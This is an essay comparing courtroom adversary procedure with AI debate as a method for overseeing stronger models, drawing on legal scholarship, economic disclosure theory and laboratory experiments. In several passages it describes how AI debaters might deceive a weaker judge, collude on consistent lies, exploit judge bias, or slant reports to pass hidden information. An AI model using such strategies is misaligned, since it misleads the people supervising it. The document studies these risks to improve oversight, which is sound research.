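# Courtroom Advocacy and AI Debate: Two Bodies of Evidence on Finding Truth Through Opposed Advocates

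## Two systems that rely on opposed advocates

The adversary system is the legal procedure of courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries, where the law grew out of the decisions of English judges. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, summarizes it as a procedure in which the parties present conflicting views of fact and law to an impartial and fairly passive arbiter, who decides which side wins what. AI debate is a newer procedure with the same basic structure. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise machines whose work they cannot check unaided. In both procedures the advocates try to win, but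 the designers expect the contest to reveal the truth.

### The trial

In a common-law trial, each side's lawyers look for witnesses, collect documents and hire experts. They then present what they have found and question the other side's witnesses. The judge keeps order and rules on points of law, and a fact-finder, usually a jury but sometimes the judge, decides what happened. *Adversarial Inquisitions* (Findley, 2012), an article prompted by wrongful convictions, treats the parties' control over investigation and presentation as the defining feature of the adversarial system. In the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, a neutral magistrate manages the investigation and develops the evidence, and the parties' lawyers do much less.

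The people who decide a common-law case start out knowing almost nothing about it. Frankel (1975), who had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years, calls the judge's ignorance an intended axiom of the system in his lecture *The Search for Truth*. Nobody investigates for the judge beforehand. The court relies on what the parties present and rarely learns what they chose to leave out.

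The best-known defence of this arrangement comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the law schools' association adopted it in 1958. Fuller argued that anyone who hears evidence needs a provisional theory of the case early on to tell which testimony is relevant. A familiar pattern seems to emerge, and the decider labels it, not necessarily out of laziness or prejudice. In the passage that Freedman quotes, "what starts as a preliminary diagnosis makes a strong imprint on the mind", and the decider then gives only part of their attention to whatever contradicts it. Opposed advocates keep two readings of the case in front of the decider, which Fuller thought was the only effective way to stop people from judging too soon.

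Freedman adds that a lawyer who will lose without better evidence has a strong reason to look for it, and that with one such lawyer on each side, the fact-finder should learn more of the facts.

Defenders of the inquisitorial system reply that a magistrate can uncover material that both parties want hidden. Freedman grants this, but points out that a magistrate who is free to pursue every lead is equally free to ignore all but the most promising one. He cites as evidence European trial judges' heavy reliance on a file compiled by the police. Bostjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, reported that nobody could read a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request and still start from the presumption of innocence. That supports Fuller's diagnosis, though it is one clerk's account in an article by a committed defender of adversary procedure. It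 gives less support to the remedy of partisan lawyers, since a one-sided file could bias a reader even if such lawyers did little to correct the bias.

### AI debate and the problem behind it

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that earn high scores. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people doing the scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. The model need not intend to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best.

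The search for ways around this is called scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise AI whose work they could not check unaided. The problem is still unsolved. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that human feedback becomes less reliable as tasks exceed people's ability to evaluate them.

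In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They can use their own knowledge, or a text or image that is too large to show the judge in full but that they may reveal in small pieces. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins, and the other loses.

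Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge might stop there and choose Bali, which sounds warmer. Then the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide. The judge could have felt ready after two moves, before hearing about the passport, or after three, before hearing about the expedited service. Although the passage doesn't mention Fuller, this stopping rule guards against the same premature labelling.

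"Debate" also refers to methods in which several AI models discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, the kind that resembles a trial.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test whether an opposing expert helps the judge. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. The expert has a 50 percent chance of having to defend the wrong answer, so the judge cannot just trust what the expert says. The experimenters doubled the consultant's space for argument and quotation so that a round of consultancy could hold as much as a round of debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a model may deliberately mislead people half the time. Their judges were 84 percent accurate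 with debate and 74 percent accurate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

### The assumption they share

Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on a theorem about idealised debaters and on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They leave it to experiment to show where that claim holds. Findley describes a similar working belief in American courts, that when two equal adversaries each do their best to prove their own version, the contest exposes falsehoods and the truth emerges. This assumption has at least three parts, which neither source separates, and any one can fail while the others hold.

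Debate depends on a false case containing a flaw that the opponent can expose. It usually does, but Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that only the debaters have seen. If neither is allowed to show it to the judge, a debater can lie about how it landed without contradicting anything the judge can check. Arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence also pose a problem, because one piece can be shaky while the conclusion is still sound. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the other side has overstated it.

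In both systems, the opponent has to be able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. In a criminal case, the person who knows of it may be a witness the defence has not interviewed. According to New York figures published in 1987 and cited by Findley, court-appointed defence lawyers investigated 27 percent of homicide cases and fewer than 8 percent of misdemeanours. An AI debater might have every relevant document and still fail to find the bad step if the false argument is too long.

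The decider also has to recognise the flaw when an advocate points it out. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look gains a great deal from an honest debater. A judge with a strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and then reject the explanation of what is wrong with it, so the best way to win could be a malicious strategy. They imagine that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with those below it, but admit that this threshold is only an intuition.

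Frankel raises a difficulty that the slogan about lying omits. The litigator's devices expose dishonest witnesses, but they can also make an honest witness look unreliable. A decider therefore has to recognize real flaws and also resist an advocate who claims to have found a flaw in a true account. The relevant comparison is between refuting lies and discrediting truths.

### Earlier comparisons of courts and debate

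When Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, they noted its resemblance to litigation and wrote that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. They also claimed an advantage over the courtroom, which is that debaters choose what to argue for and may both choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. Michael and colleagues instead assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to measure whether judges could tell the two apart. Their dishonest debater is therefore closer to a lawyer with a bad case than Irving and colleagues intended.

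The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe made the other direct comparison in a 2020 post, which drew parallels between AI debate and the law of evidence.

Michael and colleagues went furthest into the case against the courts. They list five standard complaints:

- The outcome depends on differences in skill between the advocates, and on their stock of tricks.
- In American criminal cases the prosecution has more money, the cooperation of police and forensic laboratories, and access to the crime scene.
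- Each side can keep much of its evidence secret and ambush the other with it at trial.
- Trials become so slow and costly that parties often settle for plea bargains, sometimes against the client's interests.
- Partisan handling of witnesses and evidence distorts the facts.

They take these from Frankel, Findley and an earlier judge, Jerome Frank. The evidence behind them is uneven. Frankel maintained that truth and victory are incompatible for a considerable share of the lawyers trying cases at any given time, and he said openly that he based such statements on introspection, observation, reading and talk with fellow judges. Findley could cite at least 278 people convicted of serious crimes whom DNA testing had cleared by late 2011. Those cases prove that adversary trials convict innocent people, but not that inquisitorial courts would have made fewer mistakes.

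Frankel also asked why historians and doctors, who also search for facts, manage without opposed advocates. Freedman answered that doctors can tell whether a cure works, whereas after most lawsuits nobody can be sure that the verdict matched the truth. By that reasoning, AI debate belongs with the courts, because Irving and Askell note that it is meant for questions where there is no other source of truth. If developers had one, they would train on it directly.

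Michael and colleagues doubt that an AI could simply take the inquisitor's place. A machine acting as a neutral magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and debate is supposed to solve the problem of how to supply one. They also argue that several of the complaints apply less when the advocates are machines. Using the same model on both sides can remove differences in skill and in access to information, and long arguments between machines are far more practical than long trials. They don't address ambush separately, but two debaters who have the same source text have little to surprise each other with.

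The complaint about distorted facts still applies. Michael and colleagues call it an open question whether weighing opposing versions of the facts leads to truth in the limit. Using evenly matched debaters doesn't settle that question, because it helps the honest side only if the true answer is easier to defend. If the false answer is easier to defend, two perfectly matched debaters will mislead the judge more reliably than two uneven ones.

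### Where the two systems differ

Courts cannot appoint identical lawyers to both sides, but Findley has proposed a step in that direction, an Office of Public Advocacy whose lawyers would alternate between prosecuting and defending. Both sides would also help direct the investigation. This would narrow the gap in resources and might weaken the habit of thinking like a prosecutor. Two copies of a model are more evenly matched in ability, but they may share blind spots, so a debater may miss the same mistakes in its opponent's argument that its opponent missed.

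A trial settles one dispute. A debate can do that too, but its proposers wanted it mainly for training, with the judge's verdicts as the reward from which the debaters learn. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can state its answer without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the training use by measuring whether a weaker judge labels answers more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. A jury's mistake harms the parties to one case, but if a judge makes a mistake predictably during training, the model learns to keep provoking it.

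Verdicts do shape later behaviour outside the courtroom, but more slowly. Freedman recounts how defence lawyers in one community kept pointing out that drug prosecutions relied on the uncorroborated word of a single officer. After four acquittals, the police began to use concealed transmitters and marked money.

Courts also pursue aims besides truth. Freedman argues that the adversary system protects the dignity of the individual against the state and gives people with grievances a peaceful way to press them. Findley notes that American courts will exclude relevant and reliable evidence to protect privacy, and that the rule against trying a person twice spares the accused expense and anxiety but makes verdicts somewhat less accurate. Frankel believed that courts acquit far more guilty people than they convict innocent ones, and that this is partly deliberate, to keep the risk of convicting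 the innocent small. So when a guilty defendant goes free, the contest between advocates may have failed, or the law may have worked as intended. In the 2018 proposal, AI debate has no comparable second purpose, so a verdict for the wrong answer is always an error.

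## When competing advocates reveal the truth: the 2018 debate game and economic models of disclosure

Computer scientists and economists have both proved theorems in which opposed advocates lead a poorly informed decider to the right answer. The computer scientists' theorem concerns AI debate, while the economists' results are older and mostly concern litigation. Advocates in the debate game may say anything, whereas those in most of the economic models may withhold facts but not lie about them.

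### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters give answers, take turns making statements and then receive a verdict. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debating penalises a team that fails to respond to every argument. A debater also loses if it changes its position midway. In the holiday example, a debater that switched from Alaska to Hawaii would be conceding that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

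These rules keep debates short. All the points and counterpoints about a question form a tree, in which each statement branches into the possible replies to it. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows a single path through it. The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that path only if both debaters chose their best reply at every turn. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur Go player who cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably stronger.

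Because only winning counts, a losing debater has a reason to take risks, and a misleading argument may be its best chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could award a graded score instead, so that a risky move that usually weakens a debater's position would lower its score.

### What one advocate can prove and what takes two

In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a computer program instead of a human, and the number of steps it can take grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. It can check a long sum, but it cannot try every combination of a few hundred yes-or-no choices.

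Suppose a judge must decide whether 200 wedding guests can sit at 20 tables without any two enemies sharing a table. The judge has no time to search all the seating plans, but if a good plan exists, a single advocate can present it, and the judge can quickly check it against the list of enemies. It doesn't matter whether the advocate is honest, because nobody can produce a working plan if none exists. Problems like this, in which a "yes" has a short proof that a limited judge can check, make up the class that computer scientists call NP.

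A single advocate is less useful when the answer depends on how an opponent would respond. Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win from some chess position within 40 moves. An advocate could show the judge a game that ends in checkmate, but Black may have played badly. The judge needs Black's moves to come from someone who wants Black to win. If both players are perfect, one game settles the question, and the judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see who won.

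Irving and colleagues prove that two optimal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. The proof takes two sentences because it relies on an earlier theorem that any such problem can be rewritten as a game of alternating moves with an ending that is easy to check.

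Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must then say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true figures are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is false. If she says 15 and 11, her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, and Alice must divide that range the same way. After six divisions she could be left defending the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13. Doubling the range adds only one division, so exposing a false count of the primes below a trillion would take about 40. If Alice had given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

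The judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which Alice writes out an entire calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its inputs and output.

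The debaters have to do much more work than the judge. In the prime example, both must know the true counts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the 2018 framework assumes an honest debater that can run a simulation for exponentially many steps, and that the theorem leaves out difficulties faced by debaters with limited computing power.

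### The digit experiment

Language models were too weak in 2018 to test the idea in words, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* explains, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. They first trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise a digit from six of its nonzero pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole picture. One named the correct digit and the other an incorrect one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels, and its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

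Those comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but only between two after a debate. The dishonest player also had an advantage, because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each picture and counted a loss for the honest player if any of them worked. In another version, the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess out of ten was wrong. Lying was much easier without that commitment, and accuracy fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four, which is still better than with random pixels but by a smaller margin.

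The experiment had no condition in which a single player chose the pixels, so it can't separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of an informed player on the honest side. The players were also search programs rather than trained models. They tried thousands of continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, which approximates the perfect play that the theorem assumes.

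The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink. Players also could not lie about a pixel. In that respect the experiment is closer to the economists' models, in which advocates select evidence but cannot invent it, than to the debate game it was meant to illustrate.

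Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game with human players that did allow lies. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, described it to a judge who could not see it, and could reveal one pixel each. The debaters found it extremely difficult to lie. If one made a false claim about a pixel's colour, the other could reveal that pixel and win, so when the other did not, the judge could treat the claim as true.

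### Disclosure when nobody can lie

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) restates this formally by defining a message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one.

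Suppose a plaintiff's damages are a whole number of millions of dollars from 1 to 5, and the true figure is 3. A judge hears the case without a jury. The plaintiff can prove "at least 2" or "at least 3", but not "at least 4", because that is false.

If only the plaintiff presents evidence, a naive judge will award too much. The plaintiff proves that the damages are at least 3 and then stops. The judge averages the remaining figures, 3, 4 and 5, and awards 4.

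A sceptical judge instead awards the lowest figure that the evidence leaves open. A plaintiff who proves "at least 2" gets 2, and one who proves "at least 3" gets 3. The plaintiff therefore does best by proving the full damages, and the judge learns the truth without hearing from the defendant. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) explains why such scepticism is reasonable. A plaintiff with damages of 5 would prove it, since anything vaguer would bring a smaller award, so a judge who hears something vaguer can rule out 5. A plaintiff with damages of 4 then has the most to gain from proving the exact figure, so the judge can rule out 4 as well. This reasoning, which economists call unravelling, continues down to 1.

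With an opposing party, the judge doesn't need to reason like this. The plaintiff proves that the damages are at least 3 and the defendant proves that they are at most 3, which leaves only 3. Even if the judge naively averages the figures that haven't been ruled out, the plaintiff always gains by ruling out low figures and the defendant by ruling out high ones.

The parties' interests must be opposed. If a second plaintiff who also wanted a high award replaced the defendant, both plaintiffs would prove "at least 3" and the naive judge would again award 4. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decider is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for both weaknesses. In AI debate, the zero-sum reward makes the debaters' interests opposed by design. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when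 both seem honest, but recognized that the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

Scepticism works less well when the judge doesn't know whether a silent party has evidence to withhold. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a standard model of this. To apply it to the example, suppose the five figures are equally likely and the plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of holding proof of the exact amount and otherwise has no proof. A judge who hears nothing should then award about 2.57. Plaintiffs who could prove 1 or 2 keep quiet and receive too much, while a plaintiff who lost 5 but has no documents receives about half that amount. An informed defendant would expose the low figures, but would have no reason to help the plaintiff who lacks documents. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) starts from a similar situation, in which only the party who has a piece of evidence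 sees it and must choose whether to disclose it.

Unravelling can also fail when the decision is yes or no, as most verdicts are. Suppose the judge only has to decide whether the damages exceed 2.5. The average of the five figures is 3, so a judge who hears no evidence might say yes. A plaintiff with damages of 5 then gains nothing by proving it, and one with damages of 1 can win by staying silent. Here too, an informed opponent would solve the problem by proving "at most 2" whenever that was true.

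### Who looks for the evidence

In the damages example, the parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to find it. Suppose a decider can choose one of two changes or leave things as they are, and can't observe how hard anyone searched, so an investigator's pay has to depend on the decision. A neutral investigator who has found good evidence for one change has little reason to look for evidence for the other. The two findings would cancel out, the decider would leave things as they were, and the investigator would be paid as if they had found nothing. An advocate whose pay depends on one cause succeeding always gains by finding evidence for that cause, and a second advocate will search for evidence for the other.

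This argument assumes that advocates' pay depends on the decision. If the decider could pay for information directly, a neutral investigator might do as well. A later article, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information provided and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. A debater's reward in the 2018 game also depends only on the verdict, so the economic model supports the doubts that Michael and colleagues raised about training a neutral AI investigator. The model explains why advocates search for information, but it doesn't guarantee that they can find what matters.

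*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares the two procedures in a model where the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The usual reason for preferring advocates, that the parties know more, therefore doesn't apply. The adversarial procedure is still strictly better, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. A claim is equally likely to be true or false. An investigator finds proof half the time and otherwise guesses, and so is right 75 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that the claimant can prove a true claim 80 percent of the time and the respondent can disprove a false one 20 percent of the time, so proof is still available half the time on average. If neither side proves anything, the claim is probably false, because a true claim would usually have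 come with proof. An arbitrator who rejects unproved claims will therefore decide every false claim correctly and 80 percent of the true ones, or 90 percent overall. If each party had a 50 percent chance of holding proof, both procedures would be right 75 percent of the time.

In a working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), Shin reports that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, and that the arbitrator's own information has no comparable increasing returns. This seems to conflict with the preference for evenly matched debaters. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Uneven information does less harm in Shin's model because nobody in it can lie.

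Other assumptions lead to a result less favourable to competing advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that evidence is costly, that the adversarial court compares the most favourable items from each side, and that the inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. Under these assumptions, neither procedure is always better.

### Biased juries

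In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a jury that leans towards one side before the trial and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side shows only what helps its own case. They conclude that this jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

In one economic model of disclosure, evidence consists of flips of a biased coin. Heads favour the plaintiff, tails favour the defendant, and the true probability of heads represents the merits of the case. Each side pays for its own flips and shows only the favourable ones. If the coin lands heads two times in three, the plaintiff needs 1.5 flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs three to get a tail. Favourable evidence is therefore cheaper for the side with the stronger case.

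Suppose, for simplicity, that the award is proportional to the jury's estimate of the probability of heads, and that the full amount at stake equals the cost of 135 flips. The plaintiff then does best by showing 20 heads, and the defendant by showing 10 tails. The jury sees 20 heads in 30 flips and correctly estimates the probability at two thirds, although neither side gave it a fair sample. If the jury instead leans towards the defendant as if it had already seen five tails, the defendant saves money by producing only five more tails, and the estimate is still two thirds.

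The result no longer holds if the jury is more strongly biased. If the jury starts out as if it had seen 20 tails, the defendant has no reason to produce anything. The plaintiff produces about 22 heads and gives up, and the jury's estimate is about 53 percent instead of 67.

The type of bias matters as well as its strength. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a challenge by Farmer and Pecorino, who considered a jury that misweighs evidence as it comes in. In the coin example, a jury that gives each of the defendant's tails only half its proper weight would estimate 80 percent, because neither side has a reason to correct the error. Farmer and Pecorino found that adversarial evidence can even make the initial bias worse. An AI debate judge who starts with the wrong opinion might therefore be a much smaller problem than one who consistently discounts a certain kind of argument.

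### What happens when advocates can lie

Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, objects that the argument for scepticism fails if a party can lie. In the damages example, the plaintiff would claim that the damages are exactly 5, which leaves no lower figure for the judge to assume. Some economists defend the no-lying assumption by noting that perjury is a crime. Sanchirico answers that a court needs evidence to prove perjury too. Adding an opponent doesn't help if the two sides can only make assertions. The defendant says "exactly 1", and a naive judge who splits the difference awards 3 whatever the true damages are.

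The debate game addresses this by letting the parties keep arguing. The defendant can ask how the plaintiff arrives at 5. The plaintiff says that it is 2 in medical bills and 3 in lost earnings. The defendant disputes the earnings, the plaintiff breaks them down by year, and the defendant picks the year with the false figure. The judge then only has to read one tax return. This is the prime-counting debate applied to a lawsuit, and it doesn't require anyone to be honest.

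The tax return still has to be genuine. AI debate therefore also needs some evidence that nobody can fake, as the example of the coin seen only by the debaters showed. But it needs much less such evidence than the economic models, which require every statement to be true.

Sanchirico proposes a weaker condition than honesty, which is that evidence must cost more to produce when it is false. Suppose that obeying a regulation costs a firm $100,000, and that a convincing presentation to the regulator costs $20,000 if the firm has obeyed and $140,000 if it has not. If the fine for failing to make the presentation is $130,000, a firm that disobeys will pay the fine, and one that obeys will pay for the presentation. Obeying therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it cost. The claim behind AI debate also concerns relative difficulty, but it compares lying with refuting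 the lie, whereas Sanchirico compares lying with presenting the same case truthfully. Neither condition implies the other, since a forged document, for example, may be expensive to make and still be impossible for the other side to expose.

### Which conditions fail in practice

The results need different things from the advocates, the evidence and the decider.

| Result | Advocates | Evidence | Decider |
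|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Play optimally, with unlimited computing power | May be false, but disputes end in a step that the judge can check | Checks that step correctly |
| Milgrom and Roberts, one party | Can prove the truth | Incomplete but never false | Sceptical, and knows what the party wants |
| Milgrom and Roberts, two parties | Can prove the truth and have opposed interests | Incomplete but never false | May be naive |
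| Dewatripont and Tirole | Earn more if their cause succeeds | Takes effort to find | Follows the evidence |
| Shin | Sometimes hold proof | Incomplete but never false | Knows what to conclude from silence |
| Froeb and Kobayashi | Both find it worthwhile to produce evidence | Selected but not invented | May be biased at first, but weighs both sides' evidence equally |

Courts often lack able opponents. Findley cites New York figures on defence lawyers who investigated few of their cases. Such lawyers do not produce the competing evidence that Froeb and Kobayashi's result depends on. Two copies of one AI model are equally able, but training could still make them worse critics. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to practise on, and are then beaten by a debater that starts lying again.

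Some claims can't be broken into parts that a judge can check one at a time. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject correctly support it. If the claim is false and Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be bad. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random, and a few attempts will probably be enough. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper would overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues deal with this by making Alice lose if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. This rule seems sensible for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgments, but it also means that some true claims have no acceptable argument.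 Courts face the same difficulty when a case depends on one disputed item among many.

The judge's competence is harder to establish. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to one inference that a judge could check without understanding the terms in it. They admit that this may make readers uneasy, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether people can judge such debates.

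When debate is used for training, even rare mistakes by the judge can do lasting damage. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that earlier theory assumed that debaters already know how the judge will decide. In their model, debaters have to learn this from verdicts. They prove that on some problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, but each wrong verdict can cause several more. In some cases, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a few mistakes. Training may therefore be unable to find a winning strategy for the honest side, even when the 2018 theorem guarantees that one exists.

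A judge can reach a correct verdict without receiving a fair account. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and the judge penalises only errors above a certain size. A debater can skew each report within that margin, still win, and gradually convey information about something the judge never asked about. Debaters who can't get away with false statements still choose which true ones to make and how to frame them. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an opponent corrects for that choice because the two parties are competing over the same quantity. An AI debater has no reason to correct a slanted account if doing so won't change who wins.

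## Laboratory tests of adversary procedure since the 1970s

The economic models show what advocates would do if they followed their incentives exactly. In the early 1970s, psychologist John Thibaut, law professor Laurens Walker and graduate student Allan Lind at the University of North Carolina began to test what people do in these roles.

### Two presenters and a prejudiced decider

Their first experiment, published in 1972 as *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, tested Fuller's claim that opposed advocates stop a decider from judging too soon. College students heard about a tavern brawl in which a man responded to an attack with force, and decided whether this was lawful self-defence. The evidence was 50 short factual statements, 25 on each side.

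In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaska (1975) describes how the experimenters simulated the two procedures. In the adversary version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read out the damaging statements and another at a table marked "defense" read out the favourable ones. In the nonadversary version, one person read out all fifty statements, still in two blocks. To prejudice half of the deciders, the experimenters first read them a series of cases in which similar conduct had mostly turned out to be unlawful.

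The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of students without this preparation. Prejudiced students were more likely to find the man guilty if they heard one presenter than if they heard two. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements.

In their 1977 review of *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker's book about the experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what a partisan tells them but assume that a lone presenter is balanced. The statements were the same in both versions, so if they are right, the benefit came from listeners knowing that the speaker had taken a side.

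Damaska raised the more basic problem that the case had no correct verdict. With the evidence evenly split, the students who followed their prejudice may have been right. The experiment therefore shows that a second presenter weakens an expectation, but not that this makes verdicts more accurate. Damaska also objected that the students took every statement as true, as if hearing closing arguments, and sat passively in both versions. A continental judge questions the witnesses, and without this questioning the nonadversary procedure loses its possible advantages.

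Damaska proposed a better test, in which experimenters would film a staged incident, list every fact visible in the film, and have people who had watched it testify before judges using each procedure. They could also plant a false witness. The experimenters would then check the judges' findings of fact against the film. Experiments on AI debate that use questions with known answers, such as those of Michael and colleagues, meet Damaska's main requirement because their judges' conclusions can also be checked.

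### Buying facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the advocates instead of the decider. They recruited 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case, in which a man named Adams stabbed his friend Zemp after Zemp knocked him to the floor. Each student sat in a cubicle and could buy facts from the experimenter up to five times, at a price that rose with each purchase. The student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

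The experimenters made half of the students partisans, whose pay supposedly depended partly on a favourable verdict. They told the other half, the neutral investigators, to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and paid them the same whatever the verdict. They also told each student whether the lawyer on the other side was partisan or neutral, and controlled what each student found, so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts favoured that student's side.

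Partisans investigated more thoroughly than neutral investigators only when the facts were against their clients. Partisans who faced another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts when a quarter of the facts were favourable, but only 17 when three quarters were. Neutral investigators bought between 19 and 24 in every condition. Partisans then withheld nearly everything that hurt their clients, while neutral investigators passed on almost the same mix of facts they had found.

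Lind and colleagues paired the students afterwards to see what a judge would have received from both sides together. The table shows the approximate share of facts favouring one party, here called Adams.

| Share of discovered facts that favour Adams | Both lawyers neutral | Only Adams's lawyer partisan | Both lawyers partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
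| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

When one party had the weaker case, two partisans therefore gave the judge a more even picture than the facts justified. The weaker side's extra purchases account for almost all of the difference. A quarter of the weaker side's 27.5 facts is about 7, and three quarters of the stronger side's 17 is about 13. If each side passes on only what helps it, the judge sees 7 facts against 13, or 35 percent to 65. In Froeb and Kobayashi's coin example, the jury gets an accurate picture from selective advocates because both sides pay for the same number of flips, whereas here the weaker side bought about 60 percent more facts.

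The stronger case still looked stronger, so a judge who counted facts would have reached the right verdict, but with too little confidence. The distortion could matter more in a closer case. If 40 percent of the facts favoured Adams and his lawyer still bought 60 percent more facts than the other side, slightly over half of the facts that reached the judge would favour him. Lind and colleagues tested no split between 25 and 50 percent, and the lawyer with the weaker case might not work as hard when the gap is small.

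The researchers saw a possible benefit in this levelling. The facts that turn up first may be unrepresentative, and neutral investigators pass that error on to the judge, whereas the underdog's extra search partly corrects it. They acknowledged a drawback too: if the first facts do represent the case, the judge never sees how strong the better side is. The judge didn't get more information either, since pairs of every kind presented between 18 and 21 different facts on average, with no significant differences.

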